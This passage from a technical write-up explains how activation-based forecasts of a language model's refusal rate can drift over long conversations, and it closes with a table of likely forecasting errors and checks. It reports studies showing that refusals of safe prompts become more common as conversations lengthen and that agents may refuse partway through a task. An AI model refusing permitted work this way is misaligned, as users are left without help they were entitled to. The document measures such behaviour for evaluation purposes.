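A forecast from a single request covers only the model's first response, while a system prompt applies to the whole conversation. There is limited evidence that the refusal signal survives a short exchange. In the ALTSTEER study, Kwon and colleagues preceded each harmful request with a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. Their refusal signal exceeded its threshold for 93.0% of the harmful requests alone and 89.5% after the extra exchange.

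The way activations relate to a direction can change as a conversation gets longer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction that separated true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. In replayed conversations where an AI made unusual claims, for example about its own consciousness, answers to general science questions stayed on the correct side, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched sides after a few exchanges. A game in which the model had to give opposite answers also reversed a direction for ethics.

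Lampinen and colleagues did not test refusal, and they chose conversations likely to produce large changes. But they also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. If the same is true of refusal, a curve fitted to first responses could mispredict later ones, even if the forecaster measures a new projection each time.

Refusals also change over long contexts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested 30 scenarios with 20 safe prompts each and found that refusals became more common as the conversation continued. The researchers attribute this to small departures from the expected conversation that build up. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably with context length. An agent can also begin a task and refuse partway through, which a measurement at the start can't capture.

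The size of the problem probably depends on the product. Lu and colleagues tracked long conversations and found that models moved away from their usual assistant persona most often when the subject was therapy or philosophy. Coding conversations generally stayed stable. A forecast for a programming assistant may therefore stay accurate for longer than one for a companion app.

One fix is to measure the projection at several points in a fixed set of conversations, perhaps after 1, 5 and 20 exchanges, and fit a separate curve for each point. The developer still doesn't need to generate any text for a new system prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes whether the model had written its side of the conversation or another model had, which suggests prepared conversations can work. But the developer can't use them to see how the new system prompt would have changed the earlier replies,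 so they should also sample some complete conversations.

### Likely errors and checks

| Kind of prompt or setting | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona | Predicts too many refusals if the persona blocks them in later layers | Sample responses with and without the persona text |
| Role-play | May predict more refusals when there are fewer | Compare the sign of the shift with sampled refusals |
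| Tools | Predicts too many refusals if the curve comes from chat prompts | Calibrate with tool descriptions and count unsafe calls |
| Strict answer format | Predicts too many refusals in models where the projection hardly moves | Run the same requests with and without the format rule |
| Rule for one topic | Predicts little change when one topic changes completely | Write requests on both sides of the rule and report each topic |
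| Clarification or safe help | Makes a drop in refusals look like a rise in harmful compliance | Label the six policies and forecast harmful compliance separately |
| Reasoning model | Predicts too many refusals if the signal drops before the answer | Measure again after the reasoning for a random sample |
| Long conversation | Could be wrong in either direction after the first response | Repeat the measurement at later points and sample full conversations |
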